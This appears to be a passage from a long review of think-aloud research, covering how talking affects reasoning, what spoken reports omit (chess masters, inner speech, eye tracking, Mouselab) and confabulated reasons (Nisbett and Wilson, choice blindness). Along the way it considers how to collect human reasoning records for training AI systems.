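One study in Hertzum's review compared retrospective reports with records of where people had looked. The reports matched the gaze record for 88% of the screen elements people mentioned, and people had never looked at only 3% of the elements they mentioned. This is compatible with the heavy losses in Russo's experiment because it measures how accurate the reports were, not how much they left out.

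### An average close to zero

The largest body of evidence on plain thinking aloud is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked with a matching silent condition. For plain thinking aloud, the average correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a task that half of people get right, a correlation of that size corresponds to a drop of about three percentage points in the success rate. People who talked tended to take longer. In its own studies, MeasuringU, a consultancy that tests websites, found that people thinking aloud took about 20% longer and were roughly twice as likely to drop out.

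*Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) reports that the result for plain thinking aloud rests on 47 studies and 1,995 people. This is far more evidence than Russo and colleagues had, and it makes a sizable general harm or benefit unlikely. But talking could still affect individual tasks, because the average would also be zero if it helped on half of them and hurt equally on the rest. In Russo's experiment, for example, the accuracy of talkers and silent students did not differ significantly when averaged over all four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition.

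The effect of thinking aloud can vary even on a single test. On Raven's matrices, Russo and colleagues found no significant effect. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, found that students who thought aloud solved 41% of their Raven's items, against 54% for silent students. This was one of only three significant results among 32 problems, so it may be due to chance. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores. This gain is harder to dismiss because they replicated it in a new group whose average age was 73.

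The effect of thinking aloud may depend on circumstances as well as on the task and the person. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people, half of them thinking aloud, break four-digit codes while a second task sometimes interrupted them. The effect of thinking aloud on success and speed depended on whether interruptions came by sound, by sight, by both or not at all. Time pressure did not change the effect.

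Most of these comparisons are also limited because they look at answers, and people can reach the same answer in different ways. Russo and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which talking did not change which product people chose, but led them to compare the products more by feature and less by brand. This gap in the evidence is serious for extrapolation, because two people who agree after three minutes for different reasons may well disagree after three hours.

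In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) used the task closest to ordinary open-ended thinking. They asked 44 university employees to think aloud while spending half an hour searching online and taking notes about how gut bacteria affect health. Afterwards, the participants described 21 different effects of talking, some of them opposites. Five people said it helped them focus, and three said it broke their concentration. Four said it kept them on track, while one said it led them off on tangents. Another reported that talking made them "choose a path [and] then stick to it".

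The study had no silent group, and the participants were explaining the causes of their own behaviour, which people do badly, so their answers can't establish how talking affected their thinking. The answers do give reason to look for effects that differ from person to person, which a comparison of group averages would not show. The participant who stuck to a path might have switched if they had worked in silence, which is a particular worry for anyone trying to predict how people would reason with more time.

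### Insight problems

The tennis tournament puzzle is an insight problem, meaning that the obvious approach fails and the solver has to see the problem differently. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) argued that talking should be especially harmful on such problems. For example, to see why a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." must be a fake, a solver has to recall what B.C. stands for and realise that nobody could have used it at the time. People cannot observe the process that brings such a fact to mind. If talking keeps their attention on what is easy to say, they may never recall the fact. Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

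In the first of four experiments, students stopped two minutes into each problem and either wrote down their approach and strategies or did a crossword. Those who wrote solved 36% of the problems, and those who did the crossword solved 46%. The second experiment gave similar results (37% and 48%), and students who worked without a break solved 51%. The crossword had therefore not helped, so the difference came from writing hurting performance. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account, because asking for strategies goes well beyond plain thinking aloud.

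The other two experiments were a more direct challenge, because the students only had to say whatever crossed their minds. In the fourth, some students got a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. Among those without the hint, talkers did worse than silent students by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than two points on logic problems. This is evidence against the idea that talking just uses up effort, since the logic problems were at least as hard. With the hint, talkers did worse on both kinds, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on logic problems. Schooler and colleagues suggested that the hint led students to treat the logic problems as if they needed insight too. With or without the hint, talkers were no slower on the problems they solved.

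However, those two experiments used only three insight problems, which Schooler and colleagues had picked because they showed the largest effects in the first two experiments. The results are therefore a poor guide to insight problems in general. Gilhooly and colleagues made three other criticisms. At least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, whereas the logic problems were mostly verbal. The instructions mentioned saying "anything you read", which may have led students to reread the problem and become more fixed in the wrong view of it. The students had also practised only on a logic problem.

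Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Gilhooly and colleagues cite one by Fleck and Weisberg, who used a single insight problem with 34 talkers and 18 silent controls, and one by Weisberg, who used three problems with 55 people in each group. Neither found any harm from talking. Gilhooly's group then gave 32 problems to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud, and separated insight from spatial content. After leaving out problems that nearly everyone or nearly no one solved, they got these averages:

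| Type of problem | Solved in silence | Solved aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, no insight needed | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, no insight needed | 41% | 35% |

Thinking aloud lowered scores somewhat on spatial problems, whether or not they required insight. On verbal problems, it made almost no difference when insight was needed and helped slightly when it was not. The results easily rule out a general loss of 35 points on insight problems, but a rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests they do not rule out a loss of 10.

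Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, also found a large effect. They gave each of 120 students one problem. The insight problem was to make a stick-figure deer face another way by moving one line, and 57% of students solved it in silence but only 13% while talking. The result was reversed for the non-insight problem, a puzzle like DONALD + GERALD, which 30% solved in silence and 80% while talking.

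The experiment used only one problem of each kind, and the deer problem is spatial, so it can't show whether thinking aloud impairs insight itself. The instructions also told students to explain the procedure they were using, so the experiment tested explaining as well as talking. Explaining could account for both results if it helps with problems that are solved step by step and hinders with those that aren't. *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving* (Nkenguruke, 2026), a student thesis, directly compared silence, plain thinking aloud and explaining. It found no significant difference in how many problems people solved, but with 28 participants it could easily have missed a real one.

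Plain thinking aloud probably does little harm to insight in general, but it may do some on problems that people solve by picturing them. Reasoning about a politician's claim is mostly verbal, so this is less of a concern there. However, a person with three hours to think about the claim may spend part of that time looking for a new way to see the question, and explaining their reasoning may make one harder to find.

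### What explaining does

In the studies that asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that performance improved on average.

Education research offers more evidence. In studies of self-explanation, researchers prompt learners to explain to themselves why a step in a worked example follows, or how two ideas in a text fit together. Across 69 comparisons from 64 research reports, these prompts improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who got prompts did better than about 71% of those who did not. Part of the gain may come from the extra time explaining takes. The studies also measured what people learned, rather than how well they reasoned while explaining.

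The size of the effect in the Fox meta-analysis is less certain. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, based on 27 studies with 875 people. That would put the groups more than one standard deviation apart. The figure seems more likely to be a correlation of 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation and put the groups half a standard deviation apart. Half a standard deviation is close to the result for self-explanation and is the safer figure to plan with.

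Explaining does not always help. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a forest firefighting simulation in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who worked silently. Giving reasons can also make people's preferences worse. But for step-by-step problems without much time pressure, it is reasonable to expect explaining to improve performance by around half a standard deviation, while the best guess for plain thinking aloud is no change.

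### Choosing what to ask for

Suppose a team wants records of human reasoning to train an AI system and asks contributors to write out their reasoning clearly, completely and in a way that would persuade a sceptical reader. Contributors then have to put their thoughts in order, supply reasons for steps they took without one, and answer objections they might never have considered. The need to persuade also gives them a motive to leave out their remaining doubts. The team is asking for a Level 3 report, and it will record a different, often better, process than the one contributors would have followed in silence.

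A person silently considering the politician's claim might feel that the jobs figure sounds too high, remember that they distrust this politician, and move on. If asked for a persuasive case, the same person would notice that distrust is not evidence and might look up the figure. A system trained on records of people making persuasive cases would overestimate how often people check.

That is a serious error if the aim is to describe how people think, such as which mistakes they make, when they give up, or what a particular person would conclude after three hours on their own. A model that learned from three minutes of explaining would, at best, predict the result of three hours of explaining.

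If the aim is to elicit careful judgment, the change may be welcome, because an AI system doesn't need to copy a contributor's haste. Explaining might even replace some of the extra time that slow judgments take, but higher scores on learning tests do not show that it brings people closer to their own slow judgments. A team could test this by randomly assigning people to answer after three silent minutes, three minutes of explaining, or three hours. If explaining works as a substitute, the explaining group's answers should be closer to the three-hour group's than the silent group's are. It would be better to ask contributors for their doubts than to ask them to persuade, because someone who is building a case has little reason to change their mind.

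A team that wants plain thinking aloud may not get it just by asking. Hertzum notes that people testing a product often volunteer explanations and suggestions even when the instructions aim to prevent this, perhaps because they know the purpose is to assess the product. Contributors who know an AI system will learn from their reasoning would probably do the same.

Both Russo and Schooler therefore recommend a silent control group. An open question may have no correct answer to score, but a team can still compare the two groups' final judgments, such as the probability they give that the claim is true. To have an 80% chance of detecting that talking lowers accuracy from 50% to 45%, a team needs about 1,600 independent answers in each group, whereas Russo and colleagues had 270 answers from six people.

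If talking turns out to interfere with thinking, Russo and colleagues advise giving up speed first, then completeness, and protecting the natural course of thought above all. This means more training beforehand and fewer reminders to keep talking. The advice fits Helen Durkin's 1937 observation, cited by Schooler and colleagues, that people usually go quiet just before they suddenly see a problem in a new way. A reminder after fifteen seconds of silence could come at that moment.

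## What do spoken reports leave out?

People who fall silent while thinking aloud are usually still thinking, and the recording misses those thoughts. It also misses other things while they are talking. Some of the best evidence about these gaps comes from chess. De Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) describes sessions held between 1938 and 1943 in which players of many levels, including two world champions, studied unfamiliar positions from real games and thought aloud until they chose a move. Some took twenty minutes or more, and de Groot wrote down by hand what they said.

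De Groot considered incompleteness the main defect of these records and gave four causes. Some steps never reach the player's awareness, some thoughts are not in words, and some thoughts go by too fast to say. Players also sometimes keep a thought to themselves, for instance because they spot a mistake in it before saying it.

A record with gaps like these can still be valid, meaning that the person did have every thought in it. Timothy Wilson, who had earlier questioned with Nisbett whether people know what influences them, distinguished validity from completeness in "The Proper Protocol" (*Psychological Science*, 1994). Even a report that follows all of Ericsson and Simon's rules covers only what the person was aware of, and other processes may have helped produce the answer.

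De Groot judged completeness by whether the player felt the record was faithful and whether an expert reader could follow it as an argument for the chosen move. Neither test is much use for finding steps the player was never aware of. The player can't notice that such a step is missing, and an expert reader may fill it in from experience without realising that it isn't in the record.

### What chess masters don't say

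De Groot compared five grandmasters with five "experts", who were strong players below master level, on the same position. These are the averages:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Greatest depth, counting each side's moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The grandmasters mentioned more moves per minute than the experts, but they looked no further ahead. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts chose moves that gave up the win. De Groot concluded that one generally can't tell a grandmaster's spoken report from an expert's by its form. The grandmasters had an advantage because they saw almost at once what the position was about and where to look. Paul Keres, whose report was conspicuously short, ended it by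 declaring that White would win after a certain capture. De Groot thought a judgment like this must come from intuition.

With five players in each group, this comparison could easily have missed real differences in how they searched. A later replication, *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, found that masters differed from weak players in more ways than de Groot had reported. Some differences suggested that masters search better, and others that they recognise more. So the records contain some of what distinguishes masters from weaker players, though not the part de Groot thought most important.

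In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) used a memory test to study the part of players' thinking that spoken reports leave out. They showed a chess position to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

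Chase and Simon attributed the master's recall to seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembering each group as a single item, rather than simply to a better memory. Someone who can hold five items in mind but recalls more than twenty pieces must be remembering four or five pieces as each item. They believed that the same recognition brings good moves to mind, and that long practice turns slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception. This perception happens too quickly for a player to describe, and probably outside awareness. The link to good moves is an inference, because the experiment had only one player at each level and tested memory for positions rather than the choice of a move. But it fits well with de Groot's records, in which players name the move and seldom explain how it came to mind.

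People can also pick up such a habit within a single session. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, who gave people a long series of anagrams, all scrambled by the same simple rule. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the rule but didn't report noticing any rule. When Rees and Israel used a more complicated rule, people did notice it. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the simple rule let people solve the anagrams so quickly that they held no intermediate steps in short-term memory.

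Someone who has followed economic news for twenty years may react to the politician's jobs figure in much the same way, saying "that's too high". They might be comparing it with last month's figure, or they might have heard similar claims that turned out to be false. The recording includes the verdict but not what prompted it, so a listener can't tell which new fact would change the person's mind.

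### Thinking without words

A person can also be fully aware of a thought that isn't in words. De Groot's players could sometimes describe such thoughts afterwards, but finding the words during the game would have taken time and effort they needed to think about the position.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling to study inner experience of every kind, and it gives some idea of how common wordless thinking is. People carry a beeper that goes off at random during their ordinary day. They note what was in their mind just before each beep, and an interviewer later discusses each moment with them in detail. Hurlburt argues in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* that Nisbett and Wilson's attack on introspection specifically exempted methods of this kind. When Heavey and Hurlburt sampled 30 students in 2008, they found inner speech in only about a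 quarter of the moments. In about a fifth, the students were thinking something definite without words or images. Some students never reported inner speech.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether such differences affect what people can do. They recruited 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. They gave both groups four tasks.

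In one task, people saw five words in sequence and had to type them in order. With ordinary words, those with more inner speech averaged 4.2 right, and those with less averaged 3.7. In another task, people saw two pictures and had to say whether the names of the objects rhymed. For rhymes with similar spellings, such as "sock" and "clock", those with more inner speech were right 92% of the time, and those with less were right 84% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in speed.

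The other two tasks showed no effect of inner speech. One required people to switch between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with only their memory of the last step to guide them. Researchers had expected inner speech to help with this, but people may have other ways of keeping track, including some that a microphone would not pick up. For example, Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants without an inner voice had tapped with their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other.

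These differences matter for think-aloud studies because some people may have to do more work to follow the same instruction. People who think in words can say them aloud, but others have to translate their thoughts first, so Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that they will be slower and leave more gaps. Talking may also change how they think. In the memory and rhyming tasks, people with little inner speech did about as well as the others if they said they had talked out loud. On the memory task, only 13 of the 46 said so, and they had chosen to do it, so the talking may not have caused the improvement. If it did, thinking aloud would give these people a tool they don't normally use, and their spoken reports would make their thinking look more like other people's than it is when they are silent.

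Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has no inner speech at all. Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for this condition, but Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, replied that they had only compared people who report more inner speech with people who report less. Both sides cited findings from experience sampling. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, Hurlburt objected that anendophasia concerns what people experience, and that psychologists should not treat it like a construct they need to validate. For think-aloud research, it matters only that people differ greatly in how much inner speech they have, which neither side denies.

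### Does reasoning need language?

Even people who constantly hear an inner voice may do much of their reasoning without it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it for most kinds of thought. They cite brain imaging showing that the areas that respond when people read or hear sentences respond very little when the same people do sums or solve logic problems. They also cite evidence that some people who have lost almost all ability to speak or understand speech, usually after a stroke, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what someone else believes.

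There are two main objections. First, the patients had used language for decades before losing it, so they can't show that anyone could have learned to reason this way without it. Second, occupying people's speech does harm some thinking. Nedergaard and Lupyan cite experiments in which people alternated between adding and subtracting while saying something irrelevant. They did worse if they had to remember which operation came next, but not if a symbol or colour showed it.

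Both sets of findings could be right. Language might help people keep track of where they are in a task, while other processes do the calculating or draw the inferences. A think-aloud record would then capture plans and reminders well, such as "now the tens" or "I still need to check the table", but include little of the inference itself. But people can often put a thought into words even if they didn't think it in words. The people counting their windows, for example, put mental pictures into words. So speech can still be useful evidence, although the imaging results count against treating a transcript as the reasoning itself.

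### When speech can't keep up

During a real game, a chess player might mutter "if he does that, then I can do this; he takes; then I take". This is quick to say, but nobody else could follow it, so de Groot's players had to name the pieces and squares, which even the masters found an effort. De Groot observed that when thoughts came faster than a player could say them, the player had to either skip some or deliberately think more slowly.

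The players differed in how easily they could think aloud. Max Euwe, a former world champion, was hardly disturbed by talking and thought his records gave a good picture of how he played. Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it very hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. De Groot accepted choosing fluent talkers, or training people to talk, when researchers are still forming a theory. But he objected to it when they are testing a claim about people in general, because fluent talkers may not think like everyone else. Discarding recordings with too little speech, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, raises the same problem.

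Ericsson and Simon also report that people say less, or stop talking, when a task demands a lot of them, such as when they are reorganising their whole view of the problem. People's reports are fairly complete when they are doing little work on the task. They tend not to mention information that leads straight to an action, because they hold it in mind so briefly.

Durkin noticed that people go quiet just before an insight, but also found that their earlier remarks always contained the steps that led to it. The solution felt sudden to the solver, even though the record showed it developing gradually. But Durkin's participants were solving block puzzles, which offer a limited number of things to try. An insight into a political question could come from something a person read years ago and would have had no reason to mention.

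### What people keep to themselves

De Groot told his players not to worry about mistakes, but some did anyway. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and well-known chess journalist, began one session by making elegant remarks about the position while avoiding any judgment that might prove wrong. De Groot thought Tartakower was at this point searching more for nice phrases than for a move.

People may also hide things from themselves. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, observe that people often try to block out unwanted thoughts. Someone who notices that they dislike a politician's accent, or that they hope a claim is false because of how they voted, may push the thought away before putting it into words.

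Asking people to write instead of speak may make this worse. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1972 experiment by Silveira in which the number and kind of ideas people produced on a creativity test differed noticeably between written and spoken answers. Writing was associated with evaluating and censoring ideas. Written reasoning collected for an AI system will therefore probably include fewer half-formed and embarrassing thoughts than spoken reasoning would.

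### Why the gaps matter for learning

People thinking aloud are most likely to leave out the steps they do without noticing and the steps that take all their attention. Suppose someone takes 100 steps in thinking about a claim: 50 automatic, 30 of ordinary difficulty and 20 hard. If they voice a tenth of the automatic steps, four-fifths of the ordinary ones and a fifth of the hard ones, the record will contain 5 automatic steps, 24 ordinary ones and 4 hard ones. Ordinary steps make up 30% of the thinking but 73% of the record. These numbers are invented, but any numbers like them would produce a similar bias. If people left out steps at random, each new recording would supply some of what the others lacked, but collecting more recordings won't correct a bias that they all share.

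A system trained on such recordings would get plenty of practice at the middling steps, but it would also learn to go from a question to a verdict while skipping whatever came between them. This might not matter in chess, where anyone can see the position the master was looking at. With enough games, a system could learn which moves suit which positions, whether or not it learned them the way a master does. It matters more when the cue was in the person's memory, because then the recording contains neither the cue nor the step.

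Russo and colleagues consider invented thoughts usually more serious than missing ones, because an analyst will treat an invented thought as real data. That seems right for describing the thinking that took place, but a missing step can be just as serious when predicting later thinking, since what a person thinks next may depend on it.

Ericsson and Simon describe a study of concept learning by a different Wilson, published in 1974 and 1975, in which people learned to tell which items belonged to a category. They wrote down their rule as they went along and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only their notes, and strangers sorted them using the same notes. The learners' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own first attempts. So the learners had known something at the time that they didn't write down, and a week later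 it no longer helped them.

All of the sorts agreed fairly well, so the notes contained most of what people knew. But the amount missing depended on the stage of learning. Rules that people wrote at the beginning, or once they had mastered the category, led to almost the same sorts. The sorts differed more for rules from the middle, when people were working with complicated guesses and also wrote more. Someone three minutes into a hard question is likely to be at this middle stage, so their record may be both longer and less complete than at other stages.

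### Where people look

Researchers can learn what happens during a silence by recording something besides speech at the same time. Russo and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a think-aloud record is nearly impossible to test without a second record, although they know of none as detailed as speech.

An eye tracker records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. To infer thought from this, researchers must assume that people are thinking about what they are looking at. The assumption works best when the task is to find something on a screen, and fails for someone staring out of a window. Even in chess, as Chase and Simon note, a tracker shows only the general area where a player is looking. The player may see other pieces from the corner of their eye, and the tracker can't show whether they see a knight as a threat or as a target.

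In *Combining concurrent think-aloud protocols and eye-tracking observations* (2012), people thought aloud while using websites. Silences made up 27% of the record, and during most of them people were scanning pages for information. Their eye movements showed where they got stuck without saying so. They also expressed many more doubts, judgments and frustrations than the people in an earlier study by Cooke, which had suggested that speech adds little to what eye movements already show. Eye tracking can show that someone read a sentence three times, but the person would have to say whether they found it confusing or didn't believe it.

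### What people choose to uncover

Mouselab, a computer program for studying decisions, hides each piece of information in a box that people open by moving the mouse to it or clicking on it. Someone choosing a flat, for example, might have to open separate boxes for each flat's rent, size and location. The program records which boxes people open, in what order and for how long. Researchers must assume that people take in and use what they uncover, and that having to open boxes doesn't change how they decide. The second assumption is doubtful because moving a mouse takes more effort than moving one's eyes, so people may look at less than they otherwise would.

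Mouselab records which boxes of information people open, and its evidence is most convincing when they leave a box closed. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002), pairs of people bargained over about $5, which shrank to about $2.50 after one rejected offer and about $1.25 after a second. A selfish player who expects others to be selfish too should reason backwards from the last round, which leads to an opening offer of about $1.25. Actual offers averaged over $2. Generosity could explain this, but in 10% to 20% of games the players never opened the boxes showing the later amounts, so they can't have reasoned backwards from them. A spoken record would not have settled this, because people often don't mention things they considered.

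In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning*, Callaway and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to study how people plan. Participants chose a route through a network of stops, each with a hidden gain or loss. Before setting off, they could click on a stop to reveal its value for a small fee. Someone who clicks first on the stops at the far end is probably working backwards from the best destination, and someone who stops clicking after finding a large gain has decided that further planning isn't worth the fee. The researchers compared the clicks with those of an ideal planner who weighs the benefit of each click against its fee. People came fairly close to this ideal but departed from it in systematic ways.

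Inferring planning from these clicks requires assuming that revealing a stop is like imagining it. But in ordinary planning, people don't learn the true value of an outcome by imagining it, or pay a known fee to think about it. One advantage of the method for studying longer thinking is that researchers can lower the fee and observe what else the same person looks into. However, it only works for problems that someone has already divided into boxes, and deciding what the boxes should be is a large part of the work of thinking through the politician's claim.

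### How long people take

Response times record only how long someone took to answer or make their next move. Researchers have to assume that a longer time means more steps or harder ones, rather than distraction, caution or slow finger movement.

Chase and Simon used the pauses between placing chess pieces to find where one chunk ends and the next begins. In one task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers filmed each glance back at it. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. When they looked back between pieces, the pause averaged 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the amateur and 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk, including in the memory task, where there were no glances to go by. They worried that the pauses might only reflect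 the time needed to pick up the pieces, but got the same results when players pointed to squares or wrote on a diagram instead.

Timing can also reveal differences far too small for anyone to report. In another of Nedergaard and Lupyan's tasks, people judged whether two silhouettes were identical. When the silhouettes were different, people took an average of 923 milliseconds to say so if both showed the same kind of animal, and 843 milliseconds if one was a cat and the other a dog. If the two kinds of pairs look equally alike, the extra 80 milliseconds suggest that the animals' category influenced people even though it didn't matter for the task. The delay was the same for people with more and less inner speech. But researchers can only find an influence this way if they already thought to look for it.

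### How well do speech and other traces agree?

On simple tasks, people's spoken reports match their behavior well. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1970 study by Frankel, Levine and Karpf in which people learned to tell items apart. The researchers asked people what they had based their choices on, and the answers fitted more than 90% of the choices. In a 1975 study by Ericsson, whenever people undid a pair of moves in a puzzle, they said something negative about those moves. Both tasks offered only a limited number of rules or moves, so people had less to leave out than they would with an open question.

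A second record can also help researchers interpret what people were thinking when they say too little. Laughery and Gregg (1962), whose work de Groot discusses, recorded people's remarks together with the switches they set while solving a problem, and used each record to interpret the other. De Groot also recommended playing the recording back to people as soon as they finish, so that they can explain unclear remarks and fill in gaps. Anything they add is a retrospective report, subject to forgetting and tidying up, so researchers should keep it separate from the original remarks.

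Someone who spends three hours checking a claim on a computer leaves a record besides what they say, in the searches they type and the pages they open. If they go quiet for four minutes but open a table of part-time employment, a listener at least knows which doubt they were pursuing. When they open nothing during the silence, they may be changing their mind or thinking about something unrelated.

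## When do people give reasons that did not move them?

A confabulated reason can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose someone says they doubt the politician's jobs figure because it leaves out part-time work. A listener would expect a table that includes part-time work to remove the doubt. But if the doubt came from dislike of the politician, the person may read the table and find another objection.

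### Four pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence that people give reasons that did not move them. In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. In a fuller account, Wilson and Nisbett (1978) gave the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%.

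Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied it when asked directly whether position could have affected them, usually with a worried glance. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying to influence choices with scent. They guessed that shoppers tend to hold off on the first garments they see and favour the later ones.

The percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, and a spread this uneven would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred studies. Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect among 378 people who judged nightgowns. So position very probably influenced some people's choices, but we can't tell whose. About eight more people chose the right-most pair of stockings than would be expected by chance, and the other 13 who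 chose it may have been right to deny that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly.

### Two cords

Nisbett and Wilson also relied on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People had to tie the ends of the cords together, but they could not reach one while holding the other. They soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other cord. Most people could not find this on their own. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. People then typically solved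 the problem within 45 seconds.

Maier immediately asked them how they had got the idea. They typically answered that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. After persistent questioning, just under a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

Even those people may not have remembered its effect. Maier had found that another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help anyone solve the problem. The participants who saw this useless cue before the helpful one all said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not. A twirling weight is a more plausible source for the idea of a weighted pendulum than a cord that someone has brushed against.

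### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that when people explain what influenced them, they work out which causes are plausible rather than remember which cause was at work. People do this using theories that most of their culture shares, such as that worry keeps you awake. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people they most dislike weren't there. They accepted that such explanations are correct whenever the true cause is also the obvious one, as when you dislike a stranger who walked up and hit you.

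If this is right, observers who were not there should explain people's behaviour roughly as well as the people themselves do. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed how facts like these would affect their own ratings.

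| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants and the observers gave similar answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials ought to count.

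The low correlations in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Each compares only five averages, so chance could easily produce a value of 0.14 or −0.31 even if people had some insight. Averaging also hides anyone who knew about an unusual influence on their own rating. The researchers deliberately chose facts with surprising effects on the last three ratings, so the results can't show how often people's everyday reasons are wrong. The agreement between participants and observers is harder to dismiss.

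Nisbett and Wilson argued from this experiment that a person's explanation of their own behavior is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has a general description of the situation.

### Causes that nobody attended to

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these findings, but replied that the experimenters had asked for information people never had, and had usually asked too late. They pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know their focus of attention, their feelings, their plans, and the intermediate results of their thinking. This is almost exactly what Ericsson and Simon counted as heeded information.

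Some of the questions also invited people to theorise. In one experiment, people tolerated more electric shock after taking a fake pill they believed would cause symptoms such as a pounding heart. The interviewer told them they had taken more shock than average and asked why they supposed this was. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and might have got used to shocks. Someone could give this answer without remembering anything about the experiment.

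The objection about timing is less convincing, since Nisbett and Wilson often asked their questions within seconds and Maier asked immediately. Asking even earlier would not have solved the problem. Suppose one of the shoppers had thought aloud, saying that the first pair felt rough, the third was better and the last was lovely. That would be a good think-aloud protocol, because it would record the shopper's impressions in the order they occurred, but it would not include the reason the last pair seemed lovely. Ericsson and Simon's reply therefore defends only people's reports of what they thought, not their explanations of why they thought it.

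*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This may answer the sceptics, but it helps little in inferring how someone would reason with more time. To judge whether someone would still hold a view after three hours of thought, a listener needs to know what the view depends on.

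### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals, whereas the stockings study could not show that any particular shopper was wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid a photograph over and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one.

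People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they mentioned in interviews afterwards is counted. People who could look for as long as they liked did somewhat better than those who had two or five seconds, but they still missed most swaps. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

People who missed a swap then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could only apply to the face in their hand, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others could only apply to the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. Independent raters found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations of swapped and real choices, so a listener can't rely on a speaker's tone to tell whether a reason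 is genuine.

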